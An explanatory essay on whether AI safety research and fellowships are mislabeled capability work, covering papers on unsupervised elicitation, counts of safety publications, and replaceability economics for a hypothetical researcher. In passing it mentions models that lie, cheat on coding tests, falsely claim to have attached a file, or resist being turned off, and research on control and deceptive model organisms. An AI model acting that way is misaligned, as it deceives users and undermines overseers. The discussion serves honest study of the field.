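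P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, by summing the log probability it gives each one. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled true. The weight α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

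Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on these labels and compared their accuracy with that of the same models trained on external labels.

| Task | Outside labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Checking math solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

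The outside labels for Alpaca came from individual human annotators, who make mistakes. People got only 60% of the blog posts right, so on that task the method brought out an ability in the model that its human teachers lacked.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a chat assistant. In the 2025 version of the paper, which Joseph read, they trained two assistants from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with a reward model built from human labels and one with a reward model built from labels the model generated itself. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of their head-to-head comparisons. Neither was close to a real product, since the public version of Haiku beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. A January 2026 revision used Claude 4 Sonnet instead. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and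 safety and lower on math and code. Another Anthropic reward model did the grading, so the higher safety score shows only how that model rated the responses.

Joseph thought this kind of research improved capabilities more than almost any other, since companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and need something to train against. The abstract states that the method can improve the training of frontier models. He also thought the benchmarks had little to do with safety. TruthfulQA mostly tests knowledge, as Ren and colleagues had found, and nearly all of Alpaca's requests are harmless. In the paper's example, a user asks for a sudoku puzzle. One answer claims to have attached it, and the other starts to explain how sudoku works.

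His deeper objection was that many different sets of values, including bad ones, are free of contradictions. This is a problem for anyone who might defend the method as scalable oversight. In an example from the revised paper's appendix, honesty could be labeled less harmful than lying, and writing correct code less harmful than cheating on its tests. Reversing both labels would also produce no contradiction. The method selects the decent version only because the model has already learned from human writing what "harmless" usually means.

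Wen and colleagues showed that the method fails when the model hasn't learned the right idea. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to pick the better poem without specifying that preference, and it did no better than chance. The preference was deliberately silly, but the result supports Joseph's point that the method can't supply a value the model doesn't already connect with the task.

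Joseph was less fair about the paper's purpose when he said it didn't discuss scalable oversight. It has a paragraph on using the method for alignment. People would write the principles, the model would label which answers follow them, and people would use scalable oversight techniques to check that the model had understood the principles. The experiments don't test this proposal, but the paper starts from one of the main problems in alignment, which is how to train a model on work that people can't judge.

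The earlier paper led to research that is plainly about safety. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), whose two lead authors were Anthropic fellows, tested this family of methods on three realistic difficulties and found that no method handled all three reliably.

The elicitation paper is better described as "dual-purpose" than by either side's label. Its experiments show a cheaper way to train a useful assistant, which a company would want regardless of safety, while its value for safety depends on an argument about more capable models. The same was largely true of RLHF in 2017.

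### What the program's defenders said

A commenter named Thomas didn't try to refute Joseph's reading of the papers, but said it wouldn't bother him if about one project in six turned out not to be mainly about safety and another one in six was dual-purpose. Research often ends up on a different topic than planned. The search for inverse scaling had begun years earlier at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. Thomas asked whether fellows who spent months on it and found something interesting should really publish nothing.

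That defense works well for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, where most of the safety tests showed little but the counting tasks showed a lot. It works less well for the elicitation paper, whose method did roughly what its designers wanted.

Thomas added that the world invests about 30 times more in capabilities than in safety, so a little extra capability from a safety program hardly matters. This addresses the worry that fellows speed up AI, but not the worry about people being diverted from safety work, because losing a researcher matters more if safety is the much smaller field.

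The thread then debated whether this was safetywashing. Someone who had called it a central example added that the researchers probably hadn't meant to mislead anyone. One defender, who knew many of the people involved, was confident that they cared about safety and thought both papers probably did more good than harm. Habryka, who hadn't looked into the papers, argued that good intentions do little to settle the question. A scientist at a tobacco company can sincerely believe in the company's research on cigarette safety, but readers should still be suspicious of it. His comparison is a reason to check the work. On inspection, the two papers deserve different assessments, both more favorable than Joseph suggested.

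### What an applicant needed to know

Thomas's tolerance for a few projects that aren't about safety makes sense for someone judging the whole program. If four of six projects are about safety, a donor who pays for all six gets mostly safety research, and "safety fellowship" is a fair name. But a fellow usually spends most of the program on one project. Another commenter told Thomas that applicants would want to know the odds of getting a safety project beforehand, since otherwise they might unexpectedly have to decide whether to refuse a project.

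Refusing could be difficult. One of the program's defenders said he wouldn't necessarily expect junior people who want a job to stand up to a more experienced mentor. Many fellows probably want a job at Anthropic, which often hires from the program.

Counting papers can also overstate how much of their time fellows spend on work outside safety. Six fellows co-wrote *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, but Aryo Pradipta Gema led the project and did most of the work. Others ran some of the experiments, suggested ideas or commented on drafts, and may have spent most of their fellowship on something else.

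The company has since described the program in different ways. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic still described it as "designed to accelerate AI safety research", with projects that follow the company's research priorities. A later listing, on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, says that it fosters "AI research and engineering talent". With the broader wording, applicants have more reason to ask what the projects are. A fellow could fairly complain if they relied on the older wording, turned down a job testing models for dangerous abilities, and then spent four months studying why models miscount fruit, even if every other fellow that year worked on safety.

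## How much of the published research is safety research?

Joseph objected to two papers from one fellowship. Finding out how common such papers are would require sorting thousands of papers. Several researchers have tried, usually using a language model to do much of the reading. Their counts are the nearest thing to statistics on what is called AI safety, though none of the researchers set out to find mislabeled work.

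### Narrow and broad definitions

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, which here meant work on the most advanced models and on models that pursue the wrong goals. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS.

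A paper on stopping an airline's assistant from inventing refund rules would probably count as reliability under this scheme. The team behind the count admits that the line is fuzzy and has published the model's reasoning for every safety paper so others can check it.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much broader definition. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They first kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "trust", which removed about half. They then used a language model to filter out most of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", or one in eight of the original papers.

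Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each jointly written paper among the institutions involved. By that count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These percentages include all reliability work, and even the "alignment" category includes making AI systems functional and helpful.

The data are incomplete. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, probably the best-known piece of dual-purpose research, appears only as an earlier version without its roughly 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues probably undercount Meta's papers because they didn't collect any from its website. Another 92 papers have no abstract to give the model.

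ETO, a research-tracking project linked to Georgetown University, found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and wrote its own. By that definition, it counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with 585 in the three-conference count for the same years. The definition explains only part of the gap, because ETO also counts articles published outside those conferences. Even so, anyone who quotes a figure for the size of the field should say whose definition it uses.

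### What companies gain from each topic

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked more closely at a smaller set of papers. They looked for research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three. They ended up with 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, which they sorted by topic themselves, using a language model as a check. They gave each paper only the topic that fit best.

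They also asked why a company would want to study each topic. Research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They left out staff values because they couldn't tell how these would affect the choice of topics, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow.

| Topic | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
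|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 | More helpful assistants that offend fewer people |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps ideas for better models |
| Robustness (coping with strange or hostile inputs) | 10 | Customers can use models where mistakes are costly |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and behavior | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
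| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it may make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers, so more possible uses |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 | Little benefit any time soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Help with privacy law |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Possible bad publicity and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, but little blame if they fail |
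| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Could allow the use of models the company doesn't trust |

Human feedback and robustness, which have some of the clearest commercial benefits, account for 41 of the 80 papers, or about half. A company selling a chatbot also has reasons to want alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards, which together make up 1,240 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, or 53%.

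Both totals depend on how the topics are grouped. Interpretability, the largest topic in the conference count with 657 papers, could be counted as safety research or not. It might one day reveal that a model is deceiving its users, but engineers also find it easier to improve a system they understand.

A paper can have commercial benefits without being mislabeled, and the size of those benefits varies within a topic. The human feedback category ranges from RLHF, which companies already use, to debate between models, which was far from ready for products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that pay off sooner.

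Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the count's human feedback category was far too wide. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the count, he said the category included basically any paper on later-stage training that mentioned "aligning" anything. If he is right, some of the 31 papers may be ordinary product work, and the safety label is least reliable in the largest category of company safety research.

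Strauss and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that companies study models in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use them. In a keyword search, only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or false answers. Six company papers dealt with behavior such as flattery and persuasion, and none with addiction. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and the belief that the greatest danger comes from the model itself.

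So critics who worry about catastrophe can see product development in the same kind of alignment papers that Strauss and colleagues can see as speculation about the distant future. Each may be right about some of the papers. The companies published 24 papers on false answers and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and the universities published 28, though the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. On misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customers, the companies published 8 and the universities 53.

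### Topics with few papers

Delaney and colleagues identified three topics that companies had barely studied and seemed unlikely to study much more: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They therefore expected slow progress on these topics unless governments, charities or universities paid for the work. In model organisms research, for example, a company that builds a deceptive model to study it might alarm the public and invite regulation. If the company's product later deceives someone, a court may also ask why it ignored a danger it knew about.

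The report predicted that companies would do more work on honesty, which is good for business, and on power-seeking if models began to show it. It also predicted more work on control if outsiders could show that it was promising. One reader asked why control wasn't on the list of neglected topics, since it had no papers and little obvious commercial value. The report left it off because control doesn't conflict with a company's interests, but that is a weak reason to expect a company to pay for it.

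The conference papers have similar gaps. Of the 2,328, only 9 were about control, 5 about model organisms and 3 about biological risks. Another 34 were about scheming and deception, and 55 about tests for dangerous capabilities.

These low numbers partly reflect where the researchers looked. The conference count leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, but they knew Google DeepMind had published relevant work, including a set of tests called Melting Pot. This work didn't meet their criteria, partly because a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of their search terms.

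This analysis helps donors answer the question "would the company do it anyway?" by giving a reasoned guess for each topic. These are only guesses, because Delaney and colleagues had no data on company budgets. Even a topic with strong commercial support may need outside money. Companies have good reason to develop safety tests, for instance, but also to make them easy to pass.

### Research that companies don't publish

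None of this gives the ratio of safety work to capability work inside a company. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke tried to estimate something close to it from what three companies publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He used a language model to classify each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else, then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time.

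Anthropic's share had clearly fallen, OpenAI's had risen, and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, and that people who judged only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. He also mentioned that Anthropic's decline could be explained by its product teams having begun to publish more.

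A reader soon found that the data lacked items from a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts. Finke's program had apparently read only the main site. The reader listed 15 missing items and said there were many more, a large number for a sample of 86. If most of the missing items are recent, they could account for much of the decline. One describes a copy of a model organism that other researchers can use, so a topic that looks neglected in counts of papers may be getting attention elsewhere. Finke said he would need to make a second version.

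Another reader raised a more basic objection, that companies publish little of the research that makes their best language models more capable, because competitors would use it. Finke had supposed that successful capability results would come out after about six months, but the reader said that this rarely happens. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to its chatbot, which lowers the share of its published research that is about safety.

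A company's publications can overstate how much of its research is on safety. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects. It publishes half of the safety projects and 5% of the capability projects, which makes 50 safety papers and 45 capability papers. Safety is then 10% of its projects but 53% of its papers. If the company publishes 10% of its capability projects the next year, safety falls to 36% of its papers, even though its mix of projects is the same.

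Companies hold back safety research too. According to Delaney and colleagues, a company may keep a method secret if it makes models both safer and more capable, or if it would help attackers get around a defense. The unpublished work is therefore likely to include much robustness and dual-purpose research. The share of company safety research close to products could well be higher than half. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers from Google DeepMind dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cited press reports that the company was slowing publication to protect its lead. Safety researchers there told Finke that getting permission to publish was becoming harder.

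Even the published work is hard to count. Conmy found that Delaney and colleagues had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research, because the papers' titles lacked the search terms and the company's website didn't link to them. Delaney and colleagues had already published a correction for other papers left out by a fault in their code. They declined to add the missing Google DeepMind papers, because adding papers for only one company would have made the comparison less fair. However, they had counted Anthropic's short interpretability updates, which Anthropic's website labeled as papers, but not similar posts from Google DeepMind.

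Conmy also noticed two papers that seemed to be under interpretability by mistake. One was *Discovering Agents*, a theoretical paper about what makes something an agent. The language model had put them there, but Delaney and colleagues had already moved both to other topics in their final list. Checking the labels by hand like this would be much harder with 55,794 papers.

Even a complete list would count a short update the same as a year-long project. Stein-Perlman called counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality. In the same discussion, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that counting was a poor method, but thought that work outside the companies had probably done more for safety overall. That was his own judgment of the research, and paper counts can't confirm or refute it.

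### Labels and the people behind them

Most of these counts depend heavily on titles and abstracts, where authors state the purpose of their work. Delaney and colleagues read further only when they weren't sure whether a paper belonged. If capability researchers describe their project in safety terms, as Ren and colleagues say some do, a language model that reads the abstract will probably count the project as safety research. The title *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* doesn't show whether the paper is about models that miscount fruit or models that resist being turned off. Joseph could object to the paper because he had looked at its contents.

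The counts are therefore good evidence of which topics people call safety research and how that has changed, but not of how often the name is wrong. The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% of conference papers must include a lot of new research, but some of it could come from people who always worked on robustness and now call it safety research.

The conference team wanted to score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk but didn't, because language models judged it badly and people sometimes contradicted one another. A better study would have several experts read a few hundred randomly chosen papers in full, with the authors' names hidden. If the experts couldn't agree, it would mean that many labels are disputed rather than wrong.

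Such a study would still not show whether anyone was diverted. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that the conference team could search had a confirmed link to a safety organization, program or funder on its list, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. Even allowing for the roughly 10% of affiliations that the team estimates it missed, most of the growth comes from people outside those organizations. A professor who has studied image recognition for ten years and starts calling it safety research may be mislabeling it, but has not left work on catastrophic risk.

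A label can also divert a fellow into a project that never leads to a paper, and no count of publications will include that project. Funding is only slightly easier to trace. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers, but an acknowledgment doesn't show what the grantmaker expected to get or where the money would otherwise have gone.

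## What a mislabeled job costs

Suppose the label did divert Dana from testing models at the nonprofit to working on the banks' chatbot. The nonprofit hired its second choice instead, so the loss is not all the testing she would have done. If Dana had gone to the nonprofit, the company would also have hired its second choice. The loss is therefore the difference between what Dana and the nonprofit's second choice do in the two jobs and what Dana and the company's second choice would have done in them.

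### The loss formula

In the actual world, Dana works at the company and the nonprofit's second choice tests models. In the other world, Dana tests models and the company's second choice works on the chatbot. The loss is the total risk reduction in the other world minus the total in the actual one. Grouping the terms by employer gives

loss = (Dana's value at the nonprofit − her substitute's value there) − (Dana's value at the company − her substitute's value there)

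Value here means how much a person's work lowers catastrophic risk in a year, so a job that raises the risk has negative value. Nobody can measure these values, and all the numbers below are invented.

Say Dana is worth 10 at the nonprofit and her substitute there is worth 7. The company job raises risk slightly, because a better chatbot brings in money for training more capable models, so Dana's value there is −2. Her substitute at the company would get a little less done, so his value is −1.5. The loss from Dana taking the company job is (10 − 7) − (−2 + 1.5) = 3.5. Ignoring the substitutes would give 10 − (−2) = 12.

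| Case | Nonprofit: Dana, substitute | Company: Dana, substitute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job slightly raises risk | 10, 7 | −2, −1.5 | 3.5 |
| The nonprofit's post would have stayed empty | 10, 0 | −2, −1.5 | 10.5 |
| The company would have hired nobody in her place | 10, 7 | −2, 0 | 5 |
| The job is harmless reliability work | 10, 7 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| It is harmless, and the nonprofit's second choice is as good as Dana | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0 |
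| The job is dual-purpose research that suits Dana unusually well | 10, 7 | 6, 1 | −2 |

In the last case the loss is negative, so the misleading label did some good by accident.

Most of the loss in the first case comes from the nonprofit having to hire its second choice. If the chatbot work is harmless, the loss falls only from 3.5 to 3. Who took the job that Dana turned down often matters more than how much harm the mislabeled job does, though critics and defenders tend to argue about the harm.

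The substitutes leave jobs too. If the nonprofit's second choice came from a university lab, where she was worth 2 more than the person who replaced her, the loss from Dana's diversion is 5.5 rather than 3.5. But the company's second choice is free to work elsewhere, and if he takes a safety job in which he is worth 1 more than the next applicant, the loss falls to 4.5. Those moves open or fill further jobs, and nobody can trace the effects very far.

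### "Someone else would have done it"

Before the dispute over AI jobs, people already argued that one person's choice of job is unimportant because someone else would fill the position. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2014) imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declines, someone almost as good will take the job and save perhaps nine. By taking the job, Sophie then saves one more life a week than her replacement would.

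MacAskill used this to argue that Sophie would do more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it, since whoever would otherwise take the lucrative job would probably donate little. He extended the argument to morally controversial careers. If Sophie refuses an engineering job at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide as before.

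People can use the argument to excuse taking an AI capabilities job. It can also make mislabeling look nearly harmless, because fellowships and safety employers reject so many applicants.

80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument in its early years but later retreated from it. According to its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the argument shows only that a person's real impact is smaller than it looks. Even half of a great benefit or a great harm is still a lot. The employer might also fail to fill the post, or the second choice might be much worse. The organization apologized for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version of the argument, which it had used as a partial defense of potentially harmful jobs.

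80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes a similar reply about AI. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. That is why Dana's value at the company is −2 and her substitute's is only −1.5.

Both articles add a moral objection that the loss formula leaves out. The older one gives the example that shooting someone is wrong even if a hit man is about to do it anyway. Similarly, someone who thinks it is wrong to help build dangerous systems has a reason to refuse a job doing so, even if taking it would barely change the risk.

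### How much worse is the second choice?

Even employers who receive hundreds of applications complain that losing their favorite candidate is a serious setback. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tried to explain this with a simple simulation that drew imaginary applicants at random and compared the best with the second best.

If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the second choice for a job with many applicants is nearly as good as the first. The gap between the top two shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations.

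The result reverses if ability is lognormal, like income, with most people near the bottom and a few far above everyone else. To get a lognormal score, the simulation raises e to the power of a normally distributed number. If the best applicant's exponent is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's, the best applicant is about 35% better, since e<sup>0.3</sup> is about 1.35. As the pool grows, this percentage lead shrinks a little, but the top scores rise much faster. If the median applicant scores 1, the best of ten typically scores about 4.5 and the best of a thousand about 24. The gap between first and second grows from about 2 points to about 6, so the winner can be harder to replace when more people apply.

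80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. It had seen some evidence that even doctors' output is normally distributed, but suspected that research varies more. The real gap is probably smaller than in the lognormal simulation, because employers misjudge applicants and people who would be terrible at a job or are overqualified for it mostly don't apply.

The gap between the last person hired and the next applicant also shrinks when an employer hires many people at once. In the lognormal simulation, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the difference between the first and second. A fellowship such as MATS, which made 126 offers for one summer, would therefore lose almost nothing by replacing someone who barely got in. But if its best fellow goes elsewhere, the other 125 still come, and the 127th applicant takes the open place. The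 loss is then the difference between the best fellow and that replacement, which could be large.

### Whether anyone fills the place

Dana's choice can also change how many people do each kind of work. In a textbook labor market, one extra applicant lowers wages very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and a few other workers respond by leaving for other fields. The expected number of extra jobs is

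d / (s + d)

where d measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages and s how strongly the supply of other workers does. If the two are equal, one more applicant means half a job more. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* puts the figure near zero for professions with a fixed number of training places and perhaps between 0.5 and 1 for charities, whose workers don't readily leave for better pay. It suggests a figure close to 1 for highly specialized jobs, whose employers struggle to find anyone suitable.

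Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, wrote that the trading firm Jane Street hires everyone who meets its standard. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so if they refuse, the firm has one fewer worker. Paul Christiano, who later worked on RLHF, replied in the comments that firms have to set their standards somehow and will gradually raise them if more good people enter the field, which offsets part of each newcomer's effect. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that a person who takes a job usually adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs.

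Frontier AI companies may fit Kuhn's account better than MacAskill's. 80,000 Hours takes their high salaries and fast hiring as a sign that they are short of talent. If the company would have left Dana's chatbot post empty, the substitute's value is 0 and the loss rises to 5. If the company had an even chance of filling the post, the substitute's expected value is −0.75 and the loss is 4.25.

Economists have better evidence about workers who leave a job. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker died unexpectedly, and compared them with similar firms without such a death. In the following year, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6%, and they became more likely to stay. If a firm could easily hire an equivalent worker, the death shouldn't affect what it pays everyone else. The raises went mainly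 to people in the same occupation as the dead colleague, apparently because the firm now needed them more.

Jäger and colleagues estimated from these changes that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary. Surveys of hiring and training costs usually give about one month's pay. Replacement was harder when few people nearby had the same skill. When a manager or specialist died, the wages of workers in other occupations fell, which suggests that those workers became less productive without their colleague.

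German firms with fewer than 30 employees resemble an AI nonprofit in little besides size, and hiring costs in euros don't measure risk reduction. The study is also about people who already knew their firm, so it is more relevant to a researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a mislabeled job than to an applicant who never joined. The researcher takes away knowledge of the nonprofit's tests and code that an equally talented newcomer would need months to acquire.

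The loss is probably small for a first-year fellow near the cutoff, but it could be close to the full 12 for a senior researcher whom neither employer could replace.

### One researcher in six thousand

Some people accept that capability work is dangerous but think one more person doing it changes little. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied. One of them pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so adding one more would increase that number by 1/6,000. The adviser thought this mattered much less than what the person might learn, or the influence they might gain over the field's norms.

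If 6,000 equally productive researchers were responsible for all progress in AI, each would account for about 88 minutes of progress a year. But 6,000 is a poor estimate of how many people are responsible. Many conference authors study problems that have little to do with the most capable models, and many engineers who train those models don't publish. Another adviser said that talent in AI is extremely concentrated and that the best researchers produce a large share of progress by themselves. If 300 people did most of the work that matters, each would account for an average of more than a day of progress a year.

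A small share of a very large danger can also outweigh a large benefit to one career. The adviser who made the 1-in-6,000 argument recognized that it depends on getting powerful AI sooner doing little harm to safety today. Another adviser disagreed, because some safety problems take years however many people work on them. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, or 10 years with it, and people have only 5 years after such AI arrives before someone causes a disaster. They would have to start well before it arrives, and every acceleration leaves them less time to do so.

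The argument also stops working when many people act on it. If 600 safety-motivated people each decide that they add only 1/6,000, together they add a tenth. The adviser excluded large companies and funders for this reason. 80,000 Hours quotes the argument but is wary of it because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical actions. Still, it doesn't think the reasoning is always wrong.

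Even if the argument is right, it only partly answers the complaint about mislabeling, because it concerns the harm Dana does at the company. If that harm were zero, there would still be a loss of 3 in the example, because the nonprofit lost its first choice. By the rough count of 1,400 full-time safety workers, she would have been 1/1,400 of that field, a share more than four times as large as 1/6,000.

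The adviser who stressed concentrated talent said that a talented person who picks safety over capabilities has double the impact, by slowing capabilities and speeding up safety. The impact doubles only if the harm avoided equals the benefit gained, and in Dana's case these two parts of the loss formula are 0.5 and 3.

The harm a company job does also depends on the work. In its 2024 revision of the article on AI companies, 80,000 Hours reported a common view that training ever larger models speeds up dangerous AI the most, while adjusting finished models and building applications speeds it up much less. Dana's work on banks' instructions would fall into the less harmful group. That division is less clear now that companies use so much reinforcement learning after the initial training to make their models more capable.

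### What the job teaches

Career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone do more good later) can offset the loss from a mislabeled job. One of the anonymous advisers thought that a junior person's learning at an AI company probably does more good than their small contribution to capabilities does harm. 80,000 Hours says that, for someone starting out, career capital can matter more than the direct effect of the work.

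Dana would have learned something at the nonprofit too, so only the extra career capital from the company counts. Her diversion lost 3.5 a year for two years, or 7 in total. If two years at the company make her worth 1 more per year in every later safety job than two years at the nonprofit would have, she needs seven years of later safety work to make up the loss. If there is only an even chance that she returns to safety work, she would need fourteen years for the expected gain to cover it.

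In a 2026 interview summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Todd argued that AI could take over AI research within a few years. If he is right, skills that would have helped in the 2030s are much less useful to someone trying to reduce risk, and a year in the wrong job now is a greater loss.

There is also reason to doubt that she would go back. One adviser warned that a person who joins OpenAI or Google DeepMind to learn may make friends there and come to believe that the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. The adviser would support taking a capability job to learn only if the person kept up friendships with people who worry about AI risk and kept reading about it. Another adviser had noticed that people at these companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed this partly to wishful thinking and conformity.

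Some career capital is also hard to transfer. A person who raises money for an AI company or publicizes its products may help it a lot but learn little that a safety nonprofit needs. Governments and independent evaluators might hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they are supposed to check.

### Why a safety label is worth something to an employer

A company has an economic reason to label a job as safety work. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modeled workers who care about what their employer does. They had doctors, teachers and soldiers in mind, but the model also covers for-profit firms with a cause, such as the Body Shop, which campaigned against animal testing.

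In the model, a worker's project either succeeds or fails, and the chance of success equals the worker's effort, e. Effort is unpleasant, with a cost of e²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker receives a bonus b and also enjoys a private satisfaction m from having furthered the mission. The worker chooses e to make

e(b + m) − e²/2

as large as possible, which happens when e = b + m. Satisfaction and money are therefore perfect substitutes. To get an effort of 0.6 from someone who cares only about money, the employer must offer a bonus of 0.6. If the worker's satisfaction is worth 0.2, a bonus of 0.4 is enough.

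When other employers pay well, an employer with a mission has to raise its pay too, but only to the market level minus m, the amount the mission is worth to the worker. Likewise, an employee who believes in the mission will turn down an outside offer unless it exceeds her current pay by more than m.

A misleading label can take this advantage away from a nonprofit. Suppose the nonprofit offers Dana $150,000, a company offers her $300,000, and she would give up $200,000 a year to work on catastrophic risk. If she knows that the company job isn't such work, the nonprofit's offer is worth $350,000 to her, and she takes it. If she believes that the company job is also such work, the company's offer is worth $500,000 to her, and she goes there instead. If the company had offered $400,000, the label would not have diverted her, because she would have taken that job anyway.

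Besley and Ghatak assume that workers can see what kind of employer they are dealing with, so their model doesn't directly cover false labels. They do discuss employers who abandon a mission after hiring, and expect this to discourage staff and make it harder to recruit more people who care about the mission. In the model, if m disappears, effort falls to b. So a company that relies on the label should get less work from people like Dana once they learn it is false, and probably lose some of them.

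The model fits some evidence from hospitals, where nonprofits use less performance pay for managers than for-profit hospitals do. Its predictions are harder to see at AI companies, where safety-motivated people don't have to accept low pay. 80,000 Hours lists high pay among the attractions of working there and adds that government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match it. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week, more than three times as much as MATS.

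The model predicts only that motivated staff accept less pay than they could get for other work, so high pay doesn't refute it. A safety researcher on a very large salary may have turned down an even larger one for capability work. To test the model, someone would have to compare the pay and departures of equally able safety and capability staff at the same company, but companies don't generally publish such records. There is no good evidence yet that safety titles let AI companies pay less or keep people longer.

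Money may also keep people in jobs they no longer believe in. Company pay packages often reward staying, at least for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours says some people leave later than they think they should. Others may stay because they still think the work is useful, so how long someone stays is weak evidence of whether the job was labeled correctly.

### The cost of refusing a useful job

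Distrusting an accurate label can also put someone in the wrong job. Suppose the company is also hiring for a job that reduces catastrophic risk, such as protecting its models from theft. Dana would be worth 9 there, slightly less than the 10 she is worth at the nonprofit. But few people have the right experience, and the company's second choice would be worth only 2. If Dana assumes the label is false and goes to the nonprofit, she adds 3 over her substitute instead of the 7 she would have added at the company. The loss is 4, slightly more than when she believed the false label.

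80,000 Hours thinks that some safety and security jobs at frontier AI companies are hard to fill and among the most useful anywhere, though it says that most other jobs there mainly speed up AI. In 2015, it worried that its earlier talk of replaceability had discouraged people from joining organizations that needed them, including 80,000 Hours itself. One of the anonymous advisers objected to the common advice that safety-motivated people should do only the purest safety work. The adviser argued that a complete solution will also need research closely tied to capabilities, and that people who avoid all dual-purpose work leave that research to others.

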